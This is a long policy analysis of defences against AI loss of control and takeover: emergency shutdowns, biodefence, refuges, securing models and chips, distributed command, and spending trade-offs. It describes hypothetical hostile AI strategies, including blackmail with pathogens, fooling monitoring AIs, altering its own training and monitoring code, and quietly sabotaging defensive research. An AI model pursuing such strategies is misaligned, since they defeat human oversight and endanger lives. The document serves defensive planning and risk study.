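Governments also lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report recommends a shared definition of loss of control, regular drills at AI companies and protection for employees who report danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels. At level 4, incidents are widespread and there are signs that the AI is hiding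 its strategy. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, so waiting until then to act would be too late.

Others worry that officials would act too readily. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* notes that many American states let governors suspend regulations and seize property in broadly defined emergencies. It recommends that legislators require objective, independently checked evidence before anyone can use such powers against AI, and limit how long the powers last. This is a reasonable protection against abuse, but an AI could spread further while the evidence is being checked.

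Short automatic shutdowns could reduce the conflict between speed and caution. Gruetzemacher compares them to the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. He would use these "circuit breakers" mainly for accidents, where a pause is often enough, and would take deliberate, escalating measures against an AI that is resisting. A halt that expired after a few hours unless officials renewed it could also give investigators time to work out whether they were facing an accident or a resisting AI. Gruetzemacher argues that circuit breakers should disconnect the system if they fail, so that an AI can't keep running by disabling them.

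Companies are already working on automatic shutdowns for their own systems. OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI's system includes an AI that monitors other AIs, so a model that could fool the monitor could avoid triggering the shutdown.

### Making a shutdown survivable

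A government would also have to be willing to use its powers. Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should accept the damage from a shutdown only when the incident would do comparable damage. Officials would find this rule difficult to apply because they would not know for certain how serious the threat was.

Suppose an AI would kill 1 percent of humanity, or 82 million people, and a shutdown has a 50 percent chance of stopping it. If the threat is real, the shutdown saves 41 million lives on average. Ordering it is worthwhile when the probability that the threat is real, multiplied by 41 million, exceeds the number of people the shutdown would kill.

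| Deaths the shutdown would cause | Probability of a real threat needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 50 million | More than 100%, so never |
| 10 million | 24% |
| 1 million | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.24% |

The calculation counts only deaths, so it gives no weight to keeping control of the future. But it shows how much preparation could change the decision. If stored food, manual controls and backup communications cut a shutdown's death toll from ten million to one million, leaders could act with a tenth of the certainty, and so probably sooner. A country that would starve without its networks could hardly switch them off, and the threat of a shutdown would do little to deter an AI that knew this.

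Governments should therefore spend first on making a shutdown bearable and on rehearsing it. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because Denkenberger and others have already done much of the research. Planning costs less. RAND's exercise took ten to sixteen people two hours, and they didn't have to prepare. The same method could test whether the engineers who would disconnect a cable station or an exchange know whose orders to follow and how to check that an order is genuine.

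Advance agreements between countries could also replace some of the desperate measures in Vermeer's paper. He argues that partners who had planned together could respond quickly at local, regional and national level, so that no one country would have to act alone against infrastructure worldwide. The case for spending heavily on hunter AI is weaker while no one knows whether people could control it. Vermeer wants more research on technical options, but he concludes that the lack of reliable ones makes prevention more important.

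Gruetzemacher expects preparation to deter some AIs by making a takeover harder to plan, but he acknowledges that an AI that expected people to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. If such an AI found detailed shutdown plans on a networked computer, it could learn which switches to disable and which officials to deceive.

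## Which outcome each measure hinders

Emergency shutdown is the most drastic of the six defences and probably the least reliable, so it matters a lot what the other five can do before a shutdown is needed. The table groups all six by which requirement for disempowerment or extermination they block. The costs can't be meaningfully added together because they come from plans that differ too much in scope.

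| Measure | Requirement it blocks | Main effect | When it acts | What it depends on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking pathogens | A weapon that can reach everyone unnoticed | Hinders extermination | Screening before an attempt, the rest during it | Stored masks, working sensors, officials who act on an alarm | Under $1 billion for masks, safer buildings and detection; vaccines extra |
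| Refuges | Killing the last survivors | Hinders extermination | After | Uninfected crews, secrecy, an attacker that stops searching | Under $30 million in materials to shelter 3,000 people for a year; $2 billion for one new submarine |
| Securing models and chips | Enough computing power outside human control | Hinders both | Before | Developers who want the model contained, and no equal model elsewhere | Tens of billions of dollars for government-owned SL5 data centres |
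| Distributed human command | Capture of every body able to resist | Hinders disempowerment | During | Separate software, advice and sources of information | Slower decisions, duplicated systems |
| Manual fallbacks | Lasting compliance | Hinders disempowerment | During and after | Stocks, trained crews, equipment with a manual mode | About $30 million to plan for a loss of industry; far more to refit equipment |
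| Emergency shutdown | Electricity, chips and networks | Hinders both, if it comes in time | During | Early detection, legal authority, people who can live without networks | A few hours per drill; possibly millions of deaths in use |

The sorting is rough, partly because a takeover could itself kill many people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover by hostile AIs to kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. If he is right, respirators and stored food would save many lives in a disaster that still counts as disempowerment rather than extermination.

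### Blackmail with a pathogen

An AI that held a deadly pathogen could coerce governments without releasing it. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, points out that biological weapons need less equipment than other weapons of mass destruction, with no uranium mines or centrifuges to build. He thinks an AI that could kill most of humanity this way would deal with governments as a nuclear superpower does. If officials found out that the AI was hostile and wanted to destroy its data centres, they would have to decide whether they were willing to lose most of their citizens.

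The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objects that a government should prefer even terrible losses to handing power to an AI that means to take over. Shulman replies that officials would be choosing between certain death now and promises of good treatment that might be true. He doesn't think the threat alone would be enough for a takeover, but it could stop people from interfering while the AI built robots and factories that could survive without them. The AI would then have used blackmail to meet one of RAND's four requirements for extermination, the ability to operate without human maintainers.

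Biodefence also protects against disempowerment, but it has to work far better to do that than to prevent extermination. Defences that saved only 1 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive would leave 82 million survivors, many times more than humanity needs to recover. If an AI planned to kill 1 percent and frighten the rest into obedience, the defences would have to keep more than 99 percent alive to stop it.

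Suppose a pathogen kills 60 percent of the people it infects. In an unprotected country of 50 million, it infects 90 percent of the population and kills 27 million. If masks, clean air and an early alarm hold infections to 5 percent, it kills 1.5 million, which is one-eighteenth as many but still 3 percent of the population. To keep deaths below 1 percent, the country would have to hold infections below about 1.7 percent.

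Even imperfect biodefence would make a pathogen attack harder to repeat. An AI that killed 1 percent of humanity this way would lose the advantage of surprise, and the survivors would wear masks, close borders and look for the next pathogen. Much would depend on whether masks were already stockpiled, since a second release could come months before factories could make enough. But the AI could instead kill the 1 percent with hijacked vehicles or poisoned water, and masks would not protect people from those.

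Shulman describes a more selective kind of blackmail. An AI could release a pathogen that kills slowly, having already made the cure, and treat only the people who surrendered. He thinks whole states might give in after seeing what happened to those who held out. Vaccines and drugs would probably come too late in a fast epidemic, but they matter more against a slow disease, because there is time for research and a government with its own treatment wouldn't need the AI's.

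In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Andrew Snyder-Beattie suggests that better protection could make biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems. He calls this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. Threatening to retaliate, the more familiar kind of deterrence, may not work well on an AI. Shulman explains that an AI may not care if people destroy many of its copies, as long as some survive along with enough equipment to rebuild industry. He adds that this equipment would be extremely hard to make, so an AI without it still has something to lose.

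Denial can be very expensive if it relies on medicine. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States paid well over $1 billion for more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. A single researcher later made horsepox, a closely related virus, for about $100,000. Snyder-Beattie therefore puts the attacker's cost advantage at up to 10,000 to one, or about 1,000 to one if the attacker also had to acquire expertise and evade DNA screening. Physical barriers are much cheaper because they don't have to match a particular disease. He estimates that protecting Norway would cost about $50 million, or roughly $9 per inhabitant. Even at the price of $50 per respirator used in *The four pillars*, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion, less than one B-2 bomber.

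Biodefence would also make it easier to use an off-switch. Leaders who knew that most of their people had masks and clean air would have less reason to give in if an AI threatened to start a pandemic unless they left its data centres alone.

### Surviving under an AI's control, and stopping it early

A working refuge prevents extermination but leaves the AI in control of whatever it controlled before. Shulman argues that people would have to stop a takeover much earlier, rather than rely on survivors to come out and fight. Patel points out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong outlasted a far better armed enemy. Shulman answers that the United States could destroy any fixed position in both wars but, under the ethical, legal and reputational limits on its forces, could not suppress violence by individuals. An AI that ruled a territory could watch people through billions of phones and cameras,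 and use satellites and other sensors to find anyone who had thrown their phone away.

His argument is strongest once an AI controls the skies and has working networks on the ground. Until then, crews who can keep the water running by hand can also cut the power to cameras and phone masts. Manual fallbacks would therefore give people some protection against surveillance as well as blackouts.

Securing models and chips hinders both disempowerment and extermination because it acts before the paths to them diverge. Developers therefore don't have to guess which outcome they are preventing. An AI that escaped their control could put off the choice between ruling people and killing them, or choose one and later switch to the other.

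But they need to do more than stop the theft of model weights. Shulman's main worry is that a model skilled at hacking could alter the programs that train it, monitor it and restrict what it can do, on the servers where it already runs. Its developers would keep seeing good test results and keep building it more chips and robots. He thinks staying put might suit such an AI, since there are only so many giant data centres and people know where they are. An air gap or a limit on outgoing data wouldn't prevent this, because nothing has to leave the building. Developers would have to run at least some of their monitoring on separate machines that the model can't reach.

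### How one defence can weaken another

In June 2022, depositors who could not withdraw their savings from several small banks in the Chinese province of Henan set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each resident a coloured health code that determined where they could go, with red meant for infected people and their close contacts. Sixth Tone, a Chinese online magazine, reports that 1,317 depositors received red codes, which kept some from reaching the city and stopped others from protesting there. The authorities later punished five officials, according to Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022). In early 2020, Chinese regulators had stressed that nobody should use personal information from the pandemic response for other purposes, as DigiChina's *China's COVID Apps* notes.

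A handful of local officials managed this with an ordinary public health system. An AI that captured a similar national system could confine every opponent it identified without sending police. The danger comes mainly from measures that track individuals. Wastewater sequencing doesn't identify anyone, and a respirator doesn't connect to a database. Quick testing, which accounts for a factor of three in Buterin's estimate of how far transmission could fall, does involve individuals. But the result could go to the infected person alone and wouldn't have to be sent to a gate or a ministry.

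Systems that don't monitor individuals can also give false results. An AI that controlled the sequencing software could hide a real epidemic, or invent one to make governments close their borders and keep people indoors. Both would be harder if independent laboratories ran different software on the same samples.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI makes it harder for governments to stop terrorists from developing biological weapons, unless AI has a totalitarian grip on society, in which case humans have lost control of the future anyway. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on catching every would-be attacker. It applies less to masks, filters and screening at DNA suppliers, which make an attack harder or less deadly without mass surveillance. These measures can't guarantee that no attack will happen, so a society that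 refuses mass surveillance has to accept some remaining risk.

Distributed command makes an AI takeover harder, but it also makes a worldwide shutdown harder. If nine countries control their own networks and data centres, an AI that captures one government can't order the others to stand down. But the other eight can't make that government switch off its data centres, so the AI could keep running there. A single international authority that controlled every off-switch could act faster, but it would be a more valuable target than any one government for an AI trying to take over.

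Detailed shutdown plans create a similar but smaller target. An attacker who obtained a list of which infrastructure to unplug first, which the American government lacked in Smith and colleagues' exercise, would learn which sites to defend or sabotage. Officials could keep the list on paper, divide it among agencies and avoid storing all of it on any networked computer.

A shutdown would also disrupt the other defences. Nuclear bursts could hurt people more than the AI, as Vermeer warns, and even an internet shutdown could let an epidemic grow. If laboratories had to send their data by courier and the alarm came five days late, infections that doubled every 1.6 days would grow almost ninefold during the delay, from 1 percent of the population to nearly 9 percent. An AI that expected a shutdown might release a pathogen just before it. Governments could reduce this danger by giving sequencing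 laboratories a separate radio or cable link and by distributing masks before a shutdown.

### Buterin's three conditions

Several of these conflicts arise because whoever captures a strong central defence can use it as a weapon. For this reason, Buterin would generally rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", which means making people and places harder to harm instead of relying on one power to find every threat. He thinks a powerful AI could easily subvert top-down defences and turn them against the people they protect.

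Kokotajlo also prefers armour where there is a choice, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar. In his view, we may be able to tolerate hostile weaker AIs, but the most powerful AIs at any given time must not be hostile.

Buterin says that his countermeasures will work only if three conditions hold. First, local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security, including defence against pathogens and drones, and the leading AI must not control all of those authorities. He thinks this could go either way. Some police forces already answer to a strong national command and others don't. Governments could get lazy and all depend on Palantir, an American data-analysis company, or they could combine locally developed and open-source technology.

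Buterin's argument also depends on the leading AI being unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. Many security experts think attackers will always find a way in, but he expects defenders to win in the long run. At first, a hostile AI that was the best at finding bugs would find many. Once good bug-finding AI is widely available, developers can run it on their own code before release and mathematically prove that the most important parts behave as intended. He accepts that some bugs will remain, either because people's intentions are hard to express or because nobody bothers to perfect unimportant code. But he argues that neither reason applies to the software that keeps people alive.

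His main evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, taken from a survey that an AI tool compiled for him. This is thin support for a forecast about superintelligence, and he admits that he is more optimistic than most specialists. An older problem also remains, which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in 1984. A compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions, could secretly add a master password to the login program and pass the trick on to later versions of itself, and nobody would find it by reading the code. Shulman expects hostile AIs to do something similar if people let them design the systems that robots and armies run on. Buterin proposes verifying hardware and manufacturing as well as software, but that work is at an early stage.

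The remaining condition is that the AI must not influence people so strongly that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves. Buterin hopes for a more fragmented internet and for personal AI that runs on people's own devices, is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. The Taiwanese app Message Checker already does something similar by scanning messages on the user's phone. Buterin doesn't think everyone would need such a tool in time. It might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the crucial decisions.

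Kokotajlo replies that in the AI 2027 scenario, nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The only other AI good enough to check the leading American system belongs to its Chinese rival, but it is hostile too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asks why nobody has already built an AI that can talk people out of delusions brought on by AI chatbots, if defensive AI is supposed to keep pace with harmful AI.

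Kokotajlo agrees that the three conditions could prevent a single strike that wins everything at once, but he also argues that they wouldn't be enough. France, for example, could have a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose a war against the robot armies that the American and Chinese economies had built for Consensus-1. Buterin's conditions therefore protect well against a direct lethal strike but less well against conquest.

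Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, doubts that American police forces could resist a national AI-run military. He suggests that the armed forces could buy their AI from several companies, so that no one system commanded every unit. But if all the systems were hostile, they might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Tom Davidson, who also researches AI, asks why they wouldn't side with people instead. One hostile AI could expose the others in return for a reward, and people have courts and contracts that make their promises more credible than those of an AI planning a coup. Finnveden thinks people probably wouldn't offer enough. He also doubts that people could judge which AI was telling the truth once all of them were far smarter than humans.

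### Who would build the defences

Abram Demski, who researches how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, raises a more basic problem in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. Most of Buterin's defences are advanced technology, so by 2030 the best AIs would be designing them. In AI 2027 all of those AIs are on the same side. If a sensor or vaccine would ruin their plan, they could avoid inventing it or produce a version that works poorly. Demski thinks Buterin's picture requires power to be spread much more widely among competing AIs. He isn't sure that even hundreds of AI companies would be enough, since they would all train their models in similar ways on similar data.

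Davidson is less pessimistic about this. A national rollout of equipment and an AI takeover both take years, so he thinks defenders whose AI was six months behind could still catch up. He also thinks sabotage would be risky for the AI. If people caught it failing to come up with an idea it should have had, they could retrain it and perhaps remove its hostile goals.

He suggests a test in which a company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and separately asks human experts for their own list. A good idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence of sabotage. If the AI deliberately left out five technologies that would stop it, and the experts had a 40 percent chance of thinking of each one, they would think of at least one 92 percent of the time. But an honest AI would also disagree with the experts about many items, so the test could raise suspicion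 more easily than it could prove sabotage.

Kokotajlo doubts that suspicion would be enough, and he compares the situation to OpenAI today. If its leaders cared a great deal about preventing concentrations of power, he argues, they would spend some of the company's money on better corporate governance and lobby to make it mandatory. They don't, but few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because people don't agree that the leaders obviously should do these things. A hostile AI could likewise make a show of funding all sorts of defensive projects and neglect only those that would work. Some employees would conclude that it was evil but fail to convince the rest.

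Finnveden answers that a whole company insisting on these defences would have far more influence over its AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agrees, but he expects the company's leaders to trust the AI and worry about competitors, terrorists and China. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to make the effort his test requires, and he isn't sure how much it would help.

Some defences avoid the problem because people can build them without advanced AI. People can prepare respirators, hand-operated switches, paper codes and stores of grain now, before there is an advanced AI that could tamper with them. Treatments for unknown diseases, provably secure software and AI advisers for officials are more exposed, because people would probably develop them using the AI systems they had reason to distrust.

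Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that slower AI progress would leave more time to develop and install defences. He has also challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario that explains how the hostile AIs fail. He predicts that Buterin will struggle to explain who builds the advisers that resist Consensus-1's persuasion. In the original scenario, nobody could make such advisers before 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

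## Dividing effort between the two threats

Respirators, hand-operated switches and air-gapped laboratories all cost money and compete for the same officials and engineers. Researchers disagree about which threat to address first. Some would concentrate on disempowerment, because an AI that already rules can kill people at any time. Others would first ensure that enough people survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that any defence would work against a much smarter AI, so they want to stop anyone from building one. Several RAND researchers would prepare society for every kind of AI trouble.

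### The case for guarding against disempowerment first

The Existential Risk Observatory argues in its reply to RAND that an AI could kill a population much more easily after taking control of it. Taking over a country may require few deaths, as the Dutch surrender in 1940 showed. The AI could then order some of its subjects to kill the others, as governments have done in past genocides with simple weapons. It could also tell a laboratory to make a pathogen and invent a harmless reason for the work, and it would have no deadline. If extermination usually comes after a takeover, preventing takeovers protects against both.

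A takeover may not need an especially intelligent AI. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs roughly as capable as people could win if they coordinated and came to outnumber people and have more resources. If disempowerment needs less capability than extermination, it could happen sooner, so defences against it would have to be ready sooner.

All of this assumes that an AI has to gain control before it can kill everyone. If it could kill everyone while hiding, a country might protect its institutions perfectly and still lose its entire population.

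### Whether an AI must take control before it can kill everyone

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives a reason for an AI to wait before killing people. Much of the knowledge needed to run power grids and make chips exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. Other organisations have found this knowledge hard to copy. An AI that killed these engineers would destroy the system that keeps it running. It might be able to work out what they knew, but it could be confident of that only after testing its own complete supply chain.

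Cotra and Lee disagree about how long this protection will last. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on much of what these workers know, because automating their work would be profitable. She also thinks a more intelligent AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. It might not need humanoid robots if it could invent tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology, and she is not confident that this is very unlikely.

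An AI would also have trouble hiding its preparations. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, its robots and factories would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and it would need secret data centres that could survive retaliation. Gaining power in other countries might be more productive than fighting them later. If that estimate of size is right, an AI would have to control governments or deceive them on an enormous scale before it attacked, and by then it would have completed much of a takeover.

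Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the dependence argument in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI would not have to build an industry from nothing, because it could take over existing computers and machines, use them to build better robot factories, and order its first biological components from existing DNA laboratories. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI could never do without people, but it implies a period in which the AI still needs human industry. Killing everyone during that period would be self-defeating.

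An AI's dependence on people restrains it only if it wants to survive and calculates well. When today's AI systems defy people, they sometimes seem confused or seem to be acting out a malicious character. A future system in that condition might attack before it was ready. It would probably fail to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to maintain the machines hunting for survivors, but it could kill billions. The industrial gases in RAND's third scenario are an exception, because the AI wouldn't need to survive their release.

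Control also comes in degrees. An AI might need to control one country's robot factories before it could exterminate humanity, without needing to rule any other country. Guarding that country's institutions would then help prevent extermination, but guarding institutions elsewhere would not. A direct lethal strike therefore looks less likely than a takeover, but nobody has shown that its probability is close to zero.

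### The case for putting survival first

An AI that exterminated people without first taking control would avoid most of the defences against a takeover. Separate military commands and hand-operated breakers would not stop a pathogen that is already spreading. Extinction also rules out any later correction, whereas people living under an AI could not know whether their loss of control was permanent, so they could keep looking for a way out.

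Biodefence would be worth having even if no AI ever attacked, because masks, filters and sequencing work the same way against a natural epidemic or a terrorist's pathogen. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that very few people work on the worst biological cases. Most of those who do are trying to control access to dangerous capabilities or test what AI models can do. The post predicts that access controls will fail, partly because nobody can put robust safeguards on models that anyone can download, and argues that biodefence is the approach most likely to work. It also suggests that too many people who worry about global catastrophes have moved into AI alignment.

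The US Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI the sixteenth technology priority in the commission's long-term plan. It calls for investment in AI-assisted disease surveillance and diagnosis, medical countermeasures, methods for tracing a microbe to its source, tests and safeguards for AI models, and DNA screening that adapts as threats change. Most of these would help against any outbreak.

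The Observatory's argument is the main difficulty for this position. If an AI survives its own attack and goes on to rule, it can kill the people who survived by wearing masks. Biodefence then prevents extermination only if the survivors can defeat the AI or if the AI no longer aims to kill them.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* describes a trade-off in which AI surveillance lowers biological risk but makes a takeover more likely. Masks and filters at least avoid this trade-off.

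### The case for prevention first

In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider two obvious ways to harden the world against a hostile superintelligence: screening DNA orders and securing the internet. American regulators could forbid laboratories from making dangerous sequences, but a laboratory in another country might make them for a high enough price. A blacklist of known viruses would miss new ones, and a smart enough AI might fool a more intelligent check.

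They are no more hopeful about computer security. Foreign spies can listen in on American officials through the telephone network, and regulators have struggled to close the gap. Unsophisticated AI could patch many superficial problems, but an AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous itself.

They argue that even complete success in both areas would not help for long. A superintelligence could start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. Most likely it would use a method nobody has thought of. They write that any channel through which a superintelligence can do good also lets it do harm, and conclude that the time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

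Their argument is hard to refute directly, because nobody can list the methods that people have failed to imagine. It applies much less to AIs that are only somewhat better than people at some tasks, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the ones that Britain's AI Security Institute stopped within an hour. Ordinary monitoring and isolation would have hindered both. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would add that even a superintelligence faces limits on computation, energy and information, and that each obstacle slows it down and makes it risk discovery.

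Even if defence would fail, prevention might fail as well. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 experts based in the United States to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts doubted most of the measures and became more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors least promising. They rated voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks highest, but neither would stop a determined company from building a superintelligence.

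The experts gave these answers in January and February 2025, before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and before OpenAI paused its own training. A similar survey today might give different results. Even a measure that is unlikely to pass can deserve effort if it would do enough good.

### The case for general resilience

Jackson observes that most discussion of AI concerns either extinction or extraordinary wealth. He thinks policymakers should also plan for the many futures between the two, in which AI brings large benefits but regularly causes accidents. He describes four of these, comparing AI to fire. In the mildest, small fires break out occasionally and the benefits easily outweigh the damage. In the worst, the damage greatly exceeds the benefits but stops short of global destruction.

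He addresses his argument to governments that want to win the AI race. If accidents are common, the country that gains most from AI may not be the one that develops it first. Suppose that AI brings each of two countries benefits worth 100 a year, and that accidents cost the leader 95. The leader gains 5 a year. If the other country adopts AI ten years later but has 5 percent lower accident costs, it gains 9.75 a year. Its total gains overtake the leader's about ten and a half years after it adopts AI.

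This gives governments a selfish reason to pay for measures that would also make a takeover harder. Jackson recommends that firms limit how fast AI agents can act and what they can reach, so that one faulty agent can't place thousands of orders. He wants data centres to be able to isolate one customer's misbehaving system without switching off everyone else's, and infrastructure operators to keep a way of working without AI, even at some cost. Private firms may do too little of this because a careless firm can still harm a careful one, so some coordination by industry or government would be needed.

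Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), addresses the danger of war. Frelinger and Mueller worry that states will race towards artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most intellectual work, because they expect whichever state gets it first to gain a lasting advantage. They draw on the Cold War, when a country whose missiles could survive a first strike had less reason to fire early. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Mazarr also recommends resilience, combined with mutual restraint.

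Gruetzemacher applies the idea to rogue AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines a loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher argues that in some situations where regaining control would be impossible, engineering can make it possible, though still extremely costly. Examples would be robots that obey only commands authorised by tamper-resistant hardware and power stations that people can shut down by hand. He considers such measures much easier to get through politically than a pause in AI development, and they can start immediately.

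General resilience doesn't require anyone to predict which disaster is coming. But a hostile AI would search for the weakest point in a defence, unlike an accident, so preparations that work well against accidents may do little against it. None of Jackson's four futures includes extinction. Rate limits and spare bank accounts would not stop a pathogen, so a government that funded only general resilience could remain badly exposed to a direct lethal attack.

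### How many people a takeover would kill

The choice between these positions depends partly on what would happen to people after a takeover. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that if hostile AIs took over, about half of the people now living would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years.

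Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk to AIs being indifferent to people. AIs that expanded industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even a slight wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough to save them, though perhaps only in shelters on a ruined planet.

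He puts the chance of at least a slight wish at about 85 percent. He then allows a 20 percent chance that the wish would not be enough, for example because competition among several AIs kept any of them from slowing down. This leaves a chance of about 70 percent that the wish exists and is enough. After some further adjustments, he attributes about 15 percentage points of extinction risk to industrial expansion, 4 to AIs that actively want people dead, and 5 to killing during the takeover itself.

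Killing during the takeover matters most for defence. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average. He thinks weaker AIs would probably kill more people, because they would be less sure of winning without mass killing. Defences that make a takeover harder could therefore make the remaining attempts more violent. Having many rogue AIs would also make it more likely that one of them could benefit from a pandemic. Masks and clean air could save many people in a pandemic, even if AIs eventually took over.

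These estimates are guesses, and the extinction figure depends heavily on whether AIs would care about people at all. One reader who replied to the notes could not put the chance that they would above 10 to 15 percent. Greenblatt expects AIs that don't care about people to end up killing everyone, so the reader's figure would raise the chance of extinction to at least 85 percent.

A critic of Greenblatt's estimates expects a sharper split, in which AI kills either relatively few people or nearly everyone. In the critic's view, people would fight back if the oceans were boiling, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to kill the rest of them. Armies, hospitals and power grids also tend to limit deaths until they collapse, after which deaths rise steeply. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on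 board.

The critic estimates a 63 percent chance that advanced AI kills less than 1 percent of humanity, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 29 percent chance that it kills everyone or keeps only a tiny remnant alive in captivity. These estimates include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, the critic expects about 89 percent of people to die on average.

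The critic's argument applies better to open war than to occupation. Human conquerors have often killed selectively. The Germans murdered more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, about three-quarters of the country's Jews, and left most other inhabitants alive. An AI that needed workers might likewise kill the groups that resisted it and keep the rest.

### A simple spending model

A small model can show which of these disagreements affect spending. All the probabilities in it are illustrations, not estimates. It uses four quantities:

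- D is the chance that AI disempowers humanity.
- q is the chance that extermination follows disempowerment.
- v is how bad disempowerment is compared with extinction, where 0 means no harm and 1 means equally bad.
- S is the chance of a successful direct lethal strike.

If disempowerment happens, extermination follows with probability q, and extermination counts as a harm of 1. If people instead remain alive under the AI, the harm is v. The expected harm from disempowerment is therefore D × (q + (1 − q) × v), and the expected harm from a direct strike is S.

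If one unit of spending can cut either D or S by a tenth, the gain is 0.1 × D × (q + (1 − q) × v) for a unit spent against disempowerment and 0.1 × S for a unit spent against a strike. The table gives the results for two sets of assumptions, in percentage points of extinction risk or its equivalent.

| | Takeover more likely | Strike more likely |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10% | 5% |
| q | 25% | 25% |
| v | 0.5 | 0.2 |
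| S | 2% | 8% |
| Gain from cutting D by a tenth | 0.625 points | 0.2 points |
| Gain from cutting S by a tenth | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

Spending against disempowerment gains about three times as much as spending against a strike when a takeover is more likely, but a quarter as much when a strike is more likely. If the two sets of assumptions are equally plausible, the average gains are close, at 0.41 points from cutting D and 0.50 from cutting S.

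If both kinds of spending are equally effective, preventing a strike deserves priority only when S is greater than D × (q + (1 − q) × v). With q at 25 percent and v at 0.5, S must exceed five-eighths of D. AI Impacts, Cotra and others give reasons to think a direct strike is much less likely than a takeover. If they are right, spending against disempowerment should take priority unless v is low.

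People will choose v according to their values. Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive could set v at 0.35, because Greenblatt estimates that about 35 percent of people die in takeovers that don't cause extinction. With q at 25 percent, disempowerment then counts about half as much as extinction, which matches his estimate that it would kill about half of humanity. Someone who thinks that permanent loss of control wastes most of humanity's future would choose a v close to 1.

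Whether the dispute about deaths matters also depends on v. If v is 0.9, raising q from 10 to 90 percent increases the weight of disempowerment only from 0.91 to 0.99. Greenblatt and his critic both think their disagreement should not change what most people do, and they are right for anyone whose v is that high. If v is 0.2, the same change in q raises the weight from 0.28 to 0.92. So the less bad someone thinks life under an AI would be, the more reason they have to care how likely the AI is to kill everyone after taking control.

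Even if effort does much more good against one threat at first, that doesn't justify putting all of it there. Suppose each unit of effort against a threat removes a tenth of the remaining risk from that threat, so each unit does less good than the one before. Where a takeover is more likely, after eleven units against disempowerment the next would do more good against a strike. Where a strike is more likely, the next unit would do more good against disempowerment after fourteen units against a strike.

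### Measures that reduce both risks

The model treats the two kinds of spending as separate, but biodefence can also make a takeover harder by weakening an AI's threats to release a pathogen. Where a takeover is more likely, a unit of biodefence that cuts S by a tenth does as much good as the same spending against disempowerment if it also cuts D by about 7 percent. This could happen if one takeover in ten relied on the threat of a pathogen and biodefence defeated two-thirds of those threats. Two-thirds is optimistic, because an AI could still frighten a government with a pathogen that would kill only a few percent of its people.

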